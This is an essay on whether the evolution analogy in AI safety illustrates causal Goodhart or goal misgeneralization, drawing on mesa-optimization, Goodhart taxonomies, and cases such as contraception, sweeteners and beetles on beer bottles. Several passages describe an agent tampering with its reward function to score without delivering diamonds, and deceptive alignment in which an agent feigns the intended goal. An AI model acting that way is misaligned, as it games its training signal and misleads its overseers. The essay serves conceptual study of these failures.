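# Does the evolution analogy illustrate causal Goodhart or goal misgeneralization?

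## What are the evolution analogy, causal Goodhart and goal misgeneralization?

The evolution analogy, common in writing on AI safety, compares natural selection to the training of AI systems. Over many generations, natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes. Yet people today use contraception to have sex without having children, and drink artificially sweetened soda to enjoy sweetness without the calories. Writers on AI take this as a warning that a training process can consistently reward one thing and still produce an agent that pursues something else.

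Causal Goodhart and goal misgeneralization are competing descriptions, both from AI research, of what has happened. In causal Goodhart, someone who wants to achieve a goal mistakenly acts on a proxy for it in a way that doesn't affect the goal itself. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue. The distinction matters in practice. For example, learning what is in diet soda gives someone a reason to stop drinking it if they drink it for nourishment, but not if they drink it for the taste.

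### Selection as a training process

Developers of modern AI systems choose a numerical measure of success, called the training objective, rather than writing out the behaviour they want. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal settings to improve its score. The trained network may itself search through possible plans for those that lead to some result, which is called its learned goal. The algorithm scores the network on its behaviour, so a network that behaves correctly scores well even if its learned goal is wrong.

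Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, brought in evolution to explain this gap. To a first approximation, they wrote, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, plants for instance, aim at nothing and run heuristics that selection has already filtered. Human brains do search for ways to reach goals, and so people can do things that never came up during selection, such as building computers. But people tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population. When they act in novel ways on goals of their own, they can do very badly by the measure that selection used. The decision not to have children is the paper's possible example. The parts line up like this:

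| In the biological case | In AI training | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The learning algorithm | Base optimizer |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective | Base objective |
| A human brain | The trained system | Mesa-optimizer |
| What a person wants | The learned goal | Mesa-objective |

A footnote in the paper limits the claim. Hubinger and his co-authors say that the situation with evolution is more complicated and that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They present it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case in which a process selected for X and produced agents that want Y is enough to establish that this can happen, but not how often or by what mechanism. The choice between causal Goodhart and goal misgeneralization is a choice of mechanism, so it remains open. The comparison is still disputed.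 A recent essay, *the evolution argument sucks*, expresses doubt that it has much to do with AI at all, given "the many other disanalogies between evolution and AI training".

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) make the comparison more literal in *Alignment by Socialization*. They model AI agents as lineages of copies, in which only the copies that take the rewarded action leave further copies of themselves. They also draw on economic theory about where preferences come from. One conclusion from this work is that selection need not favour preferences for fitness itself, particularly when agents have limited information or face risks that strike the whole population at once.

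Fitness has a precise sense here, and it means neither health nor simply the number of one's children. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, restate the definition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave when he invented the concept. Start with the adult offspring an individual would have in the absence of social interactions. Add the effects of that individual's own behaviour on everyone's offspring numbers, its own included, and weight each effect by relatedness, which is 1 for oneself, one half for a full sibling and 0 for a random member of the population. A trait that costs its bearer *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* offspring will spread if

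*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *r* is the relatedness between them. Helping a sister to raise three extra children at the price of one child of one's own comes out ahead, since ½ × 3 − 1 = ½. A childless life is therefore not automatically a failure by this measure, though it becomes one when the help to relatives falls short of the loss.

Levin and Grafen defend the standard view among researchers who study animal behaviour that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. They grant the critics that inclusive fitness is hard to define in a fully general mathematical model, and that the simple version assumes that the effects of different social acts add up. The phrase "as if" matters for the analogy because it describes how well an organism's traits serve a result and leaves open what, if anything, the organism wants. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of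 a bottle cap, which has no goal of its own but keeps water in the bottle because a designer optimized it to do so.

### Proxies, wants and interventions

A proxy is something that correlated with a goal in past conditions, as sweetness did with calories and sex did with offspring. People can want a proxy terminally, for itself, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Someone who works for the wages will quit when the wages stop, while someone who loves the work may stay on. As long as the wages continue, an observer may be unable to tell them apart. Likewise, when sex regularly led to children, an ancestor who pursued sex in order to have children would have behaved much like one who simply wanted sex.

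Observing a variable also differs from intervening on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with a gas grill. Normally the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. A causal graph of the grill has an arrow for each of these dependencies. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match is an intervention on the flame. The flame's height no longer depends on the knob or the igniter, so the intervention breaks the arrows that point into "flame" in the graph. The effects of an intervention only follow the arrows forward, so the meat still cooks but the knob does not move.

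Suppose a basketball coach notices that tall players are better. Long limbs make people measure taller and also help them play. Recruiting people who measure 6'8" will work tolerably well, because people who reach that height without aids have long limbs. If the coach instead puts the existing team in high heels, the players will measure four inches taller, but their limbs will be no longer and they will injure their ankles.

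### Goodhart's law and its causal form

The team in heels is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The name now covers almost any case in which people optimize a measure and it stops tracking what they cared about. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four mechanisms by which this happens, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) illustrates each with an example from basketball. Let V be the true goal and U the proxy.

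- Regressional: picking the highest U also picks the largest errors, the part of U that has nothing to do with V. Height helps, but the best player stands only 6'3".
- Extremal: very large values of U turn up in unusual circumstances, where the ordinary relation to V may not hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising U by a route that bypasses V leaves V alone. A person who wishes to be taller starts practising basketball.
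- Adversarial: making U the target gives other parties, with aims of their own, a reason to fake it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The list may be incomplete. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it overlooks several kinds of cases, many of which are better understood as conflicts between a principal and the agent acting on the principal's behalf.

Garrabrant's definition of the causal kind starts from a correlation between U and V that does not come from U causing V. Perhaps V causes U, as height contributes to skill at basketball. Perhaps some third thing causes both, as limb length does for measured height and good play. Anyone who then raises U through a mechanism that does not involve V will fail to raise V along with it. In the notation of causal models, do(U = u) stands for setting U to the value u by intervention, and the definition comes to this:

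P(V | U = u) ≠ P(V), but P(V | do(U = u)) = P(V).

Learning that U is high is good news about V. Making U high does nothing for V.

The contrast also gives us Garrabrant's test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three kinds, which is to sample from worlds in which U is already high instead of acting to raise U. If the problem goes away, it was causal. The coach who recruits tall people instead of buying heels has in effect run this test. A team of Robert Wadlows would be bad however the coach had assembled it, so that failure is extremal.

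Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that a Goodhart effect destroys the statistical relation between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". Someone, whom they call the regulator, must therefore have the goal V and use the proxy U to pursue it, a condition that matters a good deal for the evolutionary case. A short person who plays basketball for fun, and not to grow taller, has made no mistake. Garrabrant thought that people mostly avoid the naive form of the error, and his own examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded silly to him. That is some reason to be suspicious when a writer attributes the error to most people.

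### Goal misgeneralization

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. Its developers give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. The developers then put the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to a blue door, fail to do anything sensible, or navigate skilfully to a red object that is not a door.

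Going to the red object is goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the term for systems that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, R. Some aspect of the environment changes after training. The agent now earns little of R, and the reason is that it goes on acting capably while seeming to optimize another reward, R′, which differs from R. To make "seeming to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour. Either an agent produced it in pursuit of some reward, or a device produced it by following a fixed rule with no aim. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and, on average,

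P(behaviour | agent) > P(behaviour | device).

One can then use Bayes' rule to infer from the behaviour which R′ the agent is probably pursuing. In one of their experiments, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level runs to the end even when the coin is elsewhere. They also give humanity as an example, because people tend to care more about food or love than about maximizing their descendants.

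This definition requires the agent to act "capably", and later researchers test for that separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on a proxy reward that was not used in training, in levels where the proxy and the true goal differ. An agent that scores poorly on the true reward but well on the proxy is still capable but is pursuing the wrong goal.

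In specification gaming, developers write down a flawed measure and the system exploits the flaw, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that an agent can acquire an unintended goal even when the specification is correct. The maze agent received its reward of 1 for reaching doors, never for reaching red things as such. Every piece of feedback was accurate, but the feedback as a whole fitted both goals equally well. Natural selection resembles this case rather closely, because it accurately rewarded genes for how many of their copies survived and never rewarded sex as such.

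Both groups define the failure by behaviour. Shah and his co-authors state that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal or have a "desire" to pursue it. This is sensible for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read, but it leaves the human case undecided. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes, but had no idea what condoms do, might behave for years exactly like a man who wanted sex. He would look competent, childless and intent on something other than fitness. We would need to know what he wants, and why he wants it, to tell whether he had a different goal or was mistaken about how to achieve this one.

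Most people who use condoms know that condoms prevent pregnancy. They have sex without expecting a child, and doing so does not increase their reproductive fitness. Is condom use, then, a failed means to fitness or a successful means to something else?

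## Whose goal and whose action does each label require?

Sex with a condom is a failed means to fitness only if someone or something was pursuing fitness through it. That could be the couple or, in a looser sense, natural selection, which shaped the couple's desires. Whether causal Goodhart fits depends on which of them we treat as the regulator, the party that has the goal and acts on the proxy.

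Goal misgeneralization is less demanding, because nobody needs to have intended the goal that the training rewarded. Manheim and Garrabrant do build intention into their model. Their regulator has a goal G, which gives every possible state of the world a score, but knows too little to act on G directly. It acts on a metric M instead, and in the simplest case admits only the states *s* in which

M(*s*) ≥ *c*

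for some threshold *c*. Admitting some states and turning others away is selection, which is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart also takes an intervention by the regulator. They distinguish three kinds, which a teacher can illustrate:

- Metric manipulation: a teacher who wants pupils to learn changes their grades. The grades go up and the pupils know no more than before.
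- Intermediary intervention: the teacher acts on something in the chain that leads from learning to grades, for instance by slipping pupils the answers during the exam.
- Shared cause intervention: the teacher drills general test-taking skills, which used to make the same pupils do well on two different tests. Both scores may rise, but each is now a worse guide to the other.

### People as the regulator

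If people are the regulator, fitness is their goal, sex or sweetness is their metric, and using a condom or buying a diet soda is their intervention. Such a person is a fitness-striver, who aims at fitness and chooses other things for the sake of it. An adaptation-executer instead acts on evolved drives that used to promote fitness. The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that people do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. If that is right, most people lack the goal that this reading of causal Goodhart assigns to them. Whether they might still pursue fitness indirectly or without knowing it is an empirical question.

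The regulator must also have overlooked something, although Manheim and Garrabrant are not entirely clear about what. They write that causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding of the relationships involved. In their example, a planner uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The planner may have measured the wind accurately, but a large number of windmills will slow it down. Elsewhere they attribute causal Goodhart effects to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to "simple lack of foresight". The two statements are compatible if the planner understood the conditions before building but failed to foresee how the windmills would change them.

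It is hard to find such an oversight in ordinary condom use. Preventing conception is one of the main reasons people buy condoms, so the user has foreseen the effect that breaks the link between sex and offspring. To say that the user was trying to increase their fitness and made a mistake, we would have to assume they didn't know condoms prevent conception. Diet soda is a slightly better candidate, since a person could buy it for energy without reading the label.

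### Selection as the regulator

Natural selection has no intentions, so it can be a regulator only in an "as if" sense. Biologists often speak this way, and in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) defend the practice as useful and concise. They place natural selection at the top of a hierarchy of regulators, where it regulates all living things according to how well they pass on their genetic material.

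If we grant selection a goal, we still have to identify its metric. The regulator in the model uses M because it has no direct access to G. Selection doesn't need a proxy for descendants, because the lineages that grow are the ones that leave more of them. Sweetness was a proxy for nourishment in the animal's choice of food, not in selection. The liking for sweet food spread because animals that had it left more offspring than animals that did not.

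Some gap between measure and goal remains because reproduction depends partly on luck. Lightning can kill the best-adapted deer, for example. Selecting for luck along with quality is regressional Goodhart, and *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Mallein, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) applies Goodhart's name to evolution.

Elsewhere in biology, a regulator does rely on a poor proxy. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race for a place. In 1920, one observer saw 18 newborn opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test of infant quality, with speed as the proxy. The infants are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that has put its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that has developed evenly, so the mother's test can select the wrong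 infant. Natural selection is less prone to this error, because a mother whose test works badly will tend to have fewer grandchildren, however fast her young were.

The evolution analogy does not illustrate causal Goodhart because it involves no intervention. Natural selection does not set any variable to a chosen value, and it does not supply contraception. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only in a footnote, as a form of selection pressure in which each generation of states comes from those selected in the previous one. That groups it with regressional and extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is to select instead of acting and see whether the problem goes away. The test can't be applied here because natural selection already works only by selecting.

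### Selection as a principal

A regulator can also get others to act for it. According to a story about colonial India, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to kill for the reward. John and colleagues describe a similar scheme in Hanoi, where in 1902 French officials who feared the plague paid for dead rats, and later one cent for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had started rat farms. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

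Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect. An agent starts out with some goal of its own, G_A. The regulator adds an incentive tied to its metric M, so that the agent now pursues

G_A + M.

The agent then looks for ways to raise M and finds a cause, Y, that the regulator had left out because it was unobserved or had always been constant. In Hanoi, Y was the number of rats that people kept at home. The agent changes Y, and the metric rises without bringing the regulator's goal any closer. The Goodhart taxonomy discusses the cobra effect under adversarial Goodhart, because a second party with its own aims is involved, but also describes it as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation". The taxonomy therefore allows for a causal Goodhart effect in which one party has the goal and another intervenes.

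Humans fit this pattern quite well. Selection is the principal, and the drives it produced, such as the liking for sweetness, are M. Y is anything that stayed fixed in our ancestors' surroundings and that people have since learned to change. On this reading, selection has the goal and people intervene. But the rat farmers of Hanoi knew that farming rats would not get rid of them, and did it for the money. So anyone who calls contraception causal Goodhart in this sense has already conceded that people pursue something other than fitness, which is what calling it goal misgeneralization means.

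The comparison is weak in two ways. The residents of Hanoi had goals before the officials offered a bounty, whereas selection produced humans along with their goals, so there was no earlier G_A for it to add an incentive to. Also, the officials paid for tails, while selection never rewarded pleasure as such. A closer parallel would be officials who paid for nothing but, over many generations, let only the families with the fewest rats stay in the city, until most of the remaining families loved collecting tails for its own sake. These officials would have run a training process, and a descendant who bred rats for the tails would be a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

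No author seems to have used the term "causal Goodhart" for the human case. Manheim comes closest in the essay *Lotuses and Loot Boxes*. He writes that people execute adaptations instead of maximizing fitness, and that condoms and plentiful fatty food let them "wirehead", or get a reward signal without the thing it used to indicate. He then explicitly applies Goodhart's law, with whatever our natural systems of reinforcement promote as the metric and evolution's goal, fitness, as the goal.

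Manheim names adversarial Goodhart, and he mostly has sellers in mind. He thinks a person fooling around alone is "probably safe" because one individual has only so much power to optimize. He sees more danger when a company engineers a snack so that people cannot stop eating it, or puts paid lotteries, known as loot boxes, into a video game. One reader objected that fitness is hardly a suitable goal for an individual. The reply was that the essay had only drawn a parallel between evolution's "goal" and people's goals, and that clever agents with their own agenda can subvert either. So even Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy, does not treat people as regulators who aim at fitness and miss.

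### How a learned goal can track the training objective

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same subject in different terms, starting from the trained agent. They ask what causal relationship lets an agent with the wrong goal score well in training. They draw a causal graph of the training environment, with the agent's learned goal and the training objective as two nodes, and illustrate the possible relationships with robots that developers have trained to clean.

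In side-effect alignment, achieving the learned goal causes the training objective to be met. The paper's example is a robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floors, so the robot does well in training. In instrumental alignment, meeting the training objective causes the learned goal to be achieved. Here the robot's goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and the easiest way to do that is to clean the floor.

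Side-effect alignment and instrumental alignment are both special cases of what "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls proxy alignment, in which increasing some variable X advances both the learned goal and the training objective. The agent pursues X to advance its learned goal, and this also advances the training objective. If X is the learned goal, the result is side-effect alignment. If X is the training objective, the result is instrumental alignment. The paper gives no robot example in which X is neither, but one would be a robot that values the noise of its own motor. Here X is running the motor, which makes the noise and also cleans the floor.

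| Kind of alignment | Graph during training | What the robot wants | What it does given the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | learned goal → training objective | To sweep dusty floors many times | Scatters the dust and sweeps it up again |
| Instrumental | training objective → learned goal | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | Vacuums the soil out of a plant pot |
| General | learned goal ← X → training objective | The noise of its motor | Runs the motor in a cupboard |

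All three robots have a proxy as their terminal goal. They differ only in why pursuing the proxy used to produce clean floors. The same distinction applies to people. Someone who wants sex for its own sake has side-effect alignment with fitness if sex leads to children. Someone who has children as a means to company in old age has instrumental alignment, and may not have children if a dog provides enough company.

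### Can we pair the two vocabularies?

In 2019 the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar proposed a mapping from problems with an AI system's objective to the four kinds of Goodhart. Their main use for causal Goodhart is tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that produces its reward. In one test environment the designers want the agent to deliver diamonds to a goal area. The agent can alter the reward function so that it pays for rocks as well, and the reward then goes up without any more diamonds arriving. The graph has the form

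true objective → proxy ← W,

where W is whatever the agent interferes with.

Krakovna and Kumar then look at learned goals "one level down". They treat the learned goal as a specification that the training process has handed to the agent, and ask which kind of Goodhart effect each sort of misalignment resembles from the training side. They propose four pairs:

- approximate alignment, in which the learned goal is an imprecise copy of the training objective, with regressional Goodhart;
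- side-effect alignment with extremal Goodhart;
- instrumental alignment with causal Goodhart;
- deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves as if it had the right goal without having it, with adversarial Goodhart.

For instrumental alignment the causal structure matches. A clean floor leads to dust in the vacuum cleaner, and so does digging in the plant pot, which gives us

clean floor → dust in the vacuum cleaner ← potting soil.

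This is the graph for tampering with new labels. It also satisfies Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart. Finding the vacuum cleaner full is evidence that the floor has been cleaned, but filling it from the pot doesn't clean the floor.

However, a mistaken fitness-striver wants fitness for its own sake and pursues sex as a means to it, whereas the dust-loving robot wants the proxy, dust, for its own sake and pursued the training objective only as a means. When the robot digs up the plant, it makes no mistake about how to get dust. Its behaviour counts as Goodhart only from the standpoint of the developers, who wanted a clean floor and did not touch the plant. As in the cobra effect, one party has the goal and another acts. Instrumental alignment therefore shows how a broken link can take the form of causal Goodhart, but it doesn't support the idea that the agent was trying to achieve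 what its training rewarded.

The pairing of side-effect alignment with extremal Goodhart is less secure, because the causal graph that held in training does not determine how the link between proxy and goal will later break. The pairing suits the sweeping robot, since a floor gathers only so much dust and a robot pursuing a very high number of sweeps will eventually have to make its own. But if the robot counts strokes of its brush and the bristles fall out, it can keep sweeping at its usual rate and clean nothing, so the link breaks without an extreme number of strokes. Contraception looks more like this second case, since a couple can use it while having sex no more often than their ancestors did.

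The mapping also has no separate place for the general case, where X raises both, although causal Goodhart can occur there too. The motor-loving robot in its cupboard bypasses the floor, much as the basketball coach's high heels bypass the players' limbs. Krakovna and Kumar offered their mapping tentatively and asked readers to point out pairs that seemed wrong, so these points are more amendments than refutations.

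### Proxy failure as one category for everything

John and colleagues instead drop the distinctions and group Goodhart's law, the cobra effect and many related ideas under one name, proxy failure. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents based on a proxy. This creates pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain causes of the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. Agents then shift towards those causes, either deliberately or because selection favours the agents that happen to use them. This pressure does not always lead to failure, because a regulator that is itself under selection may correct or replace a bad proxy.

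None of this requires awareness. The regulator can be a government, a peahen choosing a mate or a circuit in the brain. In their account of addiction, the agents are neural representations of possible actions, which compete for the brain's limited resources. Dopamine is a proxy for value, and drugs raise dopamine levels directly.

An advantage of this breadth is that every claim of failure has to come with a named regulator and goal. They insist that failure is relative to the regulator's goal, not the agent's. Their treatment of the sweetener aspartame shows the difference this makes. The sweet receptor on the tongue evolved to pick out energy-rich foods, and aspartame triggers it about 200 times as powerfully as ordinary sugar does. Judged by the receptor's evolutionary purpose, the proxy has failed. But they describe the case as "proxy appropriation", in which a higher-level goal makes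 use of a lower-level failure, because people choose sweeteners precisely to get the taste without the calories. Drinking diet soda to avoid sugar is a success for the person who drinks it.

But we cannot use the concept of proxy failure to decide which of our two labels is right. John and colleagues explicitly allow the goal in their account of the brain to be the organism's fitness, its utility or its wellbeing. They also regard causal and adversarial Goodhart as functionally equivalent, differing only in the mechanism that raises the proxy. Drinking diet soda would be proxy failure relative to fitness both for a person who wants fitness and wrongly thinks the soda will help, and for a person who doesn't care about fitness and likes the taste. In a commentary published with the article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie distinguishes fitness from welfare more sharply. He points out that birth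 control "increases welfare but reduces numbers of offspring", and argues that over a single lifetime people's goals must be based on patterns of reward, because natural selection is too slow to set them.

*The sterile society*, a recent paper in evolutionary psychology, extends the broad view. It describes agents as pursuing their goals through proxies, because pursuing complex goals directly would often take too much energy and computation. In the human case, this wording assumes that fitness is the agent's goal, which is the point in dispute. If fitness was never the agent's goal, the agent is not pursuing it through proxies.

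Breadth also blurs what happens to the goal. In Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart the true goal stays where it was. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, borrows the term "proxy failure" but reserves it for cases in which maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse by the true standard. Neth's example has two good things, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose sum is the true value. Resources are limited, so that

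2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, with *x* and *y* at least 0.

Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with *x* at about 4.25 and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. If they started from 3 of each, the total has fallen from 6 and the proxy has failed. If they started from 2 of each, the total has risen slightly from 4, so the proxy has not failed, even though they did the same thing. The damage comes from a trade-off in which happiness uses up resources that beauty needed. People who spend their evenings on a hobby may have fewer children because of this kind of trade-off, not because they bypassed anything, as they would with a condom. Both the hobby and the condom can accurately be called cases of proxy failure, but that label doesn't distinguish how they come about.

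### Do the labels compete?

The two labels conflict only when the regulator is the person. Causal Goodhart is then partly a claim about motive, because it implies that people want fitness and choose sex or sweetness as a means to it, while goal misgeneralization implies that they want sex and sweetness for their own sake. Both labels can still partly apply, since someone can enjoy sex for its own sake and also hope for a child.

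Once selection or a developer is the regulator, the conflict disappears. "Goal misgeneralization" then names what the agent is after, and "causal Goodhart" names one of the ways in which a proxy can come apart from the training objective. The two vary independently, as a robot trained to clean floors can show:

| | An action bypasses the floor | The proxy goes to an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants a clean floor and uses the proxy as a guide | It judges its progress by the dust it has collected, and vacuums a plant pot | It judges its progress by the strokes of its brush, and scrubs until the varnish comes off |
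| The robot wants the proxy | It wants dust, and vacuums a plant pot | It wants strokes, and scrubs until the varnish comes off |

The robots in each column do the same thing. Those in the top row are mistaken about how to get a clean floor, so their failures are Goodhart effects in the strict sense, causal in the left column and extremal in the right. Those in the bottom row have misgeneralized goals and have made no mistake by their own standards. A developer who sees only the damage to the plant can tell that the link broke causally, but not which robot caused the damage.

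## How do contraception, sweeteners and plentiful sugar each break the link to fitness?

Plentiful sugar, diet soda and contraception have different causal graphs, though writers on the evolution analogy often treat them as a single kind of failure. With plentiful sugar, the causal links between sweetness and fitness all still hold, but people pursue sweetness too far. A sweetener provides the proxy, sweet taste, without the calories that contribute to fitness. Contraception leaves the proxy, sex, unchanged but blocks conception, a later step on the path to fitness.

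### Plentiful sugar

For our ancestors the graph was roughly

sugar → calories → survival → offspring,

and all of these arrows still hold. Sugar supplies calories, and people die without calories. But sugar used to be scarce, so our ancestors rarely had the chance to eat a harmful amount, and an appetite for as much as possible served them well.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that eating *s* units of sugar a day adds

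10*s* − *s*²

to a person's health. Someone who can find at most one unit gains 9 by eating all of it. The gain peaks at five units and is back to zero at ten. At twelve, the person is 24 points worse off than with no sugar at all. Below one unit the curve is almost the straight line 10*s*, so the rule "more is better" would have guided our ancestors as well as full knowledge of the curve.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of extremal Goodhart "model insufficiency". A simplified relationship is close enough in the range where someone learned it, but optimization then pushes the metric out of that range. The other form is a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different beyond some point. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

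Garrabrant used sugar as his example of extremal Goodhart when he first set out the four categories. One reader thought it was a poor example, arguing that a taste for sugar was a way of finding calories and that our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies, a packaged sponge cake, if they had had any. On this view, the problem is our open-ended preference for something that eventually becomes bad for us, rather than a hacked signal.

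Garrabrant replied that this was why the example was correct. People "learned" that sugar is good from a training set that contained little of it, and when they got better at obtaining sugar, the proxy stopped working. The reader still didn't want to count extrapolation beyond the data as Goodhart's law. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between training and later conditions should count, but he thought a mismatch does count when the conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone has been optimizing for it.

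They disagreed partly because they had different goals in mind. Sugar has remained a reliable proxy for calories, even in a Twinkie. Garrabrant meant sugar as a proxy for what is good for us, and that relation reverses at high doses. His reading is the relevant one because the evolution analogy is about fitness. His test for causal Goodhart leads to the same conclusion. If we select people who already eat enormous amounts of sugar, instead of feeding anyone more, they will still be unhealthy.

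### Artificial sweeteners

The reader's preferred example of Goodhart's law was artificial sweetener, which separates sweetness from calories even when neither is unusually high. Here sweetness needs a place of its own in the graph:

calories ← sugar → sweetness ← sweetener.

Sugar causes both the sweet taste and the calories, but the taste does not cause the calories. In a world without sweeteners, a sweet taste is good evidence of calories because sugar has almost certainly produced it. If someone adds aspartame to a glass of water, the water becomes sweet but its calories don't change. This fits Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart.

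Sweeteners give sweetness a second cause, so we can no longer infer from tea's sweetness that it is fattening. Sugar's causal links remain intact here too, and a lump of it still makes tea both sweeter and more fattening.

John and colleagues list sweetness as a proxy for nutrition, and their diagram covers this case. It separates causes of the proxy alone, causes of the goal alone and causes of both. Aspartame causes only sweetness, plain lentils provide nutrition with very little sweetness, and a ripe fruit provides both. They argue that optimizing the proxy also steers the search for new options towards things that raise only the proxy. The rat bounty in Hanoi led people to farm rats, and sweetness similarly acquired a second cause because people's liking for it gives companies a reason to develop sweeteners.

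It also matters who does the sweetening. Someone who stirs aspartame into coffee intervenes on its sweetness. A shopper who takes the sweetest drink on the shelf, and happens to pick a diet one, only selects among drinks that other people have made. Causal Goodhart takes an intervention, so a shopper who is wrong about what makes the drink sweet runs into a regressional or extremal effect instead. Manheim and Garrabrant call one such case an "ignored additional cause", where

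metric = goal + *X* + noise

and the regulator has overlooked *X*. For the shopper, *X* is the amount of sweetener. On a shelf that mixes sugary and diet drinks, sweetness is simply a noisier guide to calories than it used to be. So even for a shopper who wanted calories, "causal Goodhart" would be a slightly loose description of the purchase.

### Contraception

Sweetness doesn't cause calories, but sex does cause offspring:

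sex → conception → birth.

Contraception breaks the causal link between sex and conception. A couple can have sex as often as before, so the proxy (sex) stays the same while the goal (fitness) falls.

Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart does not cover contraception, because it excludes proxies that cause the goal, and sex causes births. Making our ancestors have more sex would have increased births. The usual test doesn't point to causal Goodhart either. If we select the couples who already have the most sex, without changing anyone's behavior, many of them use contraception, so the gap between sex and births remains.

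We could instead take the proxy to be sexual pleasure, which gives a forked graph:

pleasure ← sex → conception.

A contraceptive still blocks the branch that leads to the goal and leaves the proxy alone. Masturbation would be the counterpart of diet soda, because it produces the pleasure without intercourse, which used to cause both pleasure and conception. It therefore fits causal Goodhart's graph better than condoms do.

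Biologists draw a similar distinction without having to decide what the animal wants. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, discuss animals that settle in a poor habitat although a better one is available. They explain that such a trap can arise when a habitat becomes more attractive without getting better, gets worse without becoming less attractive, or becomes both more attractive and worse.

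In one of their hypothetical cases, an insect-eating bird decides where to settle by how fresh and green the leaves are, because green places usually have plenty of insects later in the season. Foresters then spray part of the wood to kill the insects. The leaves stay green, so the bird is just as likely to settle there, but it finds little to eat. Contraception also leaves the cue as strong as before while removing the payoff. But people choose contraception themselves, usually to get this result, whereas the bird had no part in the spraying.

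If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, they look fresher than normal, and the bird prefers the place with no insects. Robertson and Hutto call this a severe trap, unlike an equal-preference trap, in which the animal just fails to tell the good habitat from the bad one.

### Beetles on beer bottles

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded short brown beer bottles. To check that the bottles were attracting the beetles, the researchers placed four on open ground. Within half an hour, beetles had come to two of them.

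The males fly and the females cannot, so a male has to spot a female on the ground. The colour of the bottle and the small bumps in its glass apparently resemble a female's wing cases. Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* adds that wine bottles, which were a different brown, attracted no beetles. National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* describes how ants can attack a male while he is trying to mate with the bottle.

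The graph has the same shape as the one for sweeteners:

chance of offspring ← female → brown, bumpy surface ← bottle.

This small test did not offer the males a choice between a bottle and a female, so it cannot establish that they prefer bottles. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck made such a comparison with gull chicks in 1950. The chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's bill. Robertson and Hutto require more than a preference test to show that an animal is in an ecological trap. Researchers must show that the animal prefers one option, or at least likes both equally, and that it does worse as a result. Few published studies met that standard.

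The beetle's ignorance matters for choosing between our two labels. The beetle presumably does not know that mating leads to offspring. It may have mistaken a bottle for a female, but it cannot have mistaken the bottle for a means to fitness, because it has no plan to increase its fitness. Someone who has read the label on a diet soda is even less mistaken. The beetle did not intervene on anything either, since a person threw the bottle away. The probabilities still follow the pattern in Garrabrant's definition, so that pattern can arise where nobody is pursuing the goal. Finding it in human behaviour is therefore no evidence that people are pursuing fitness.

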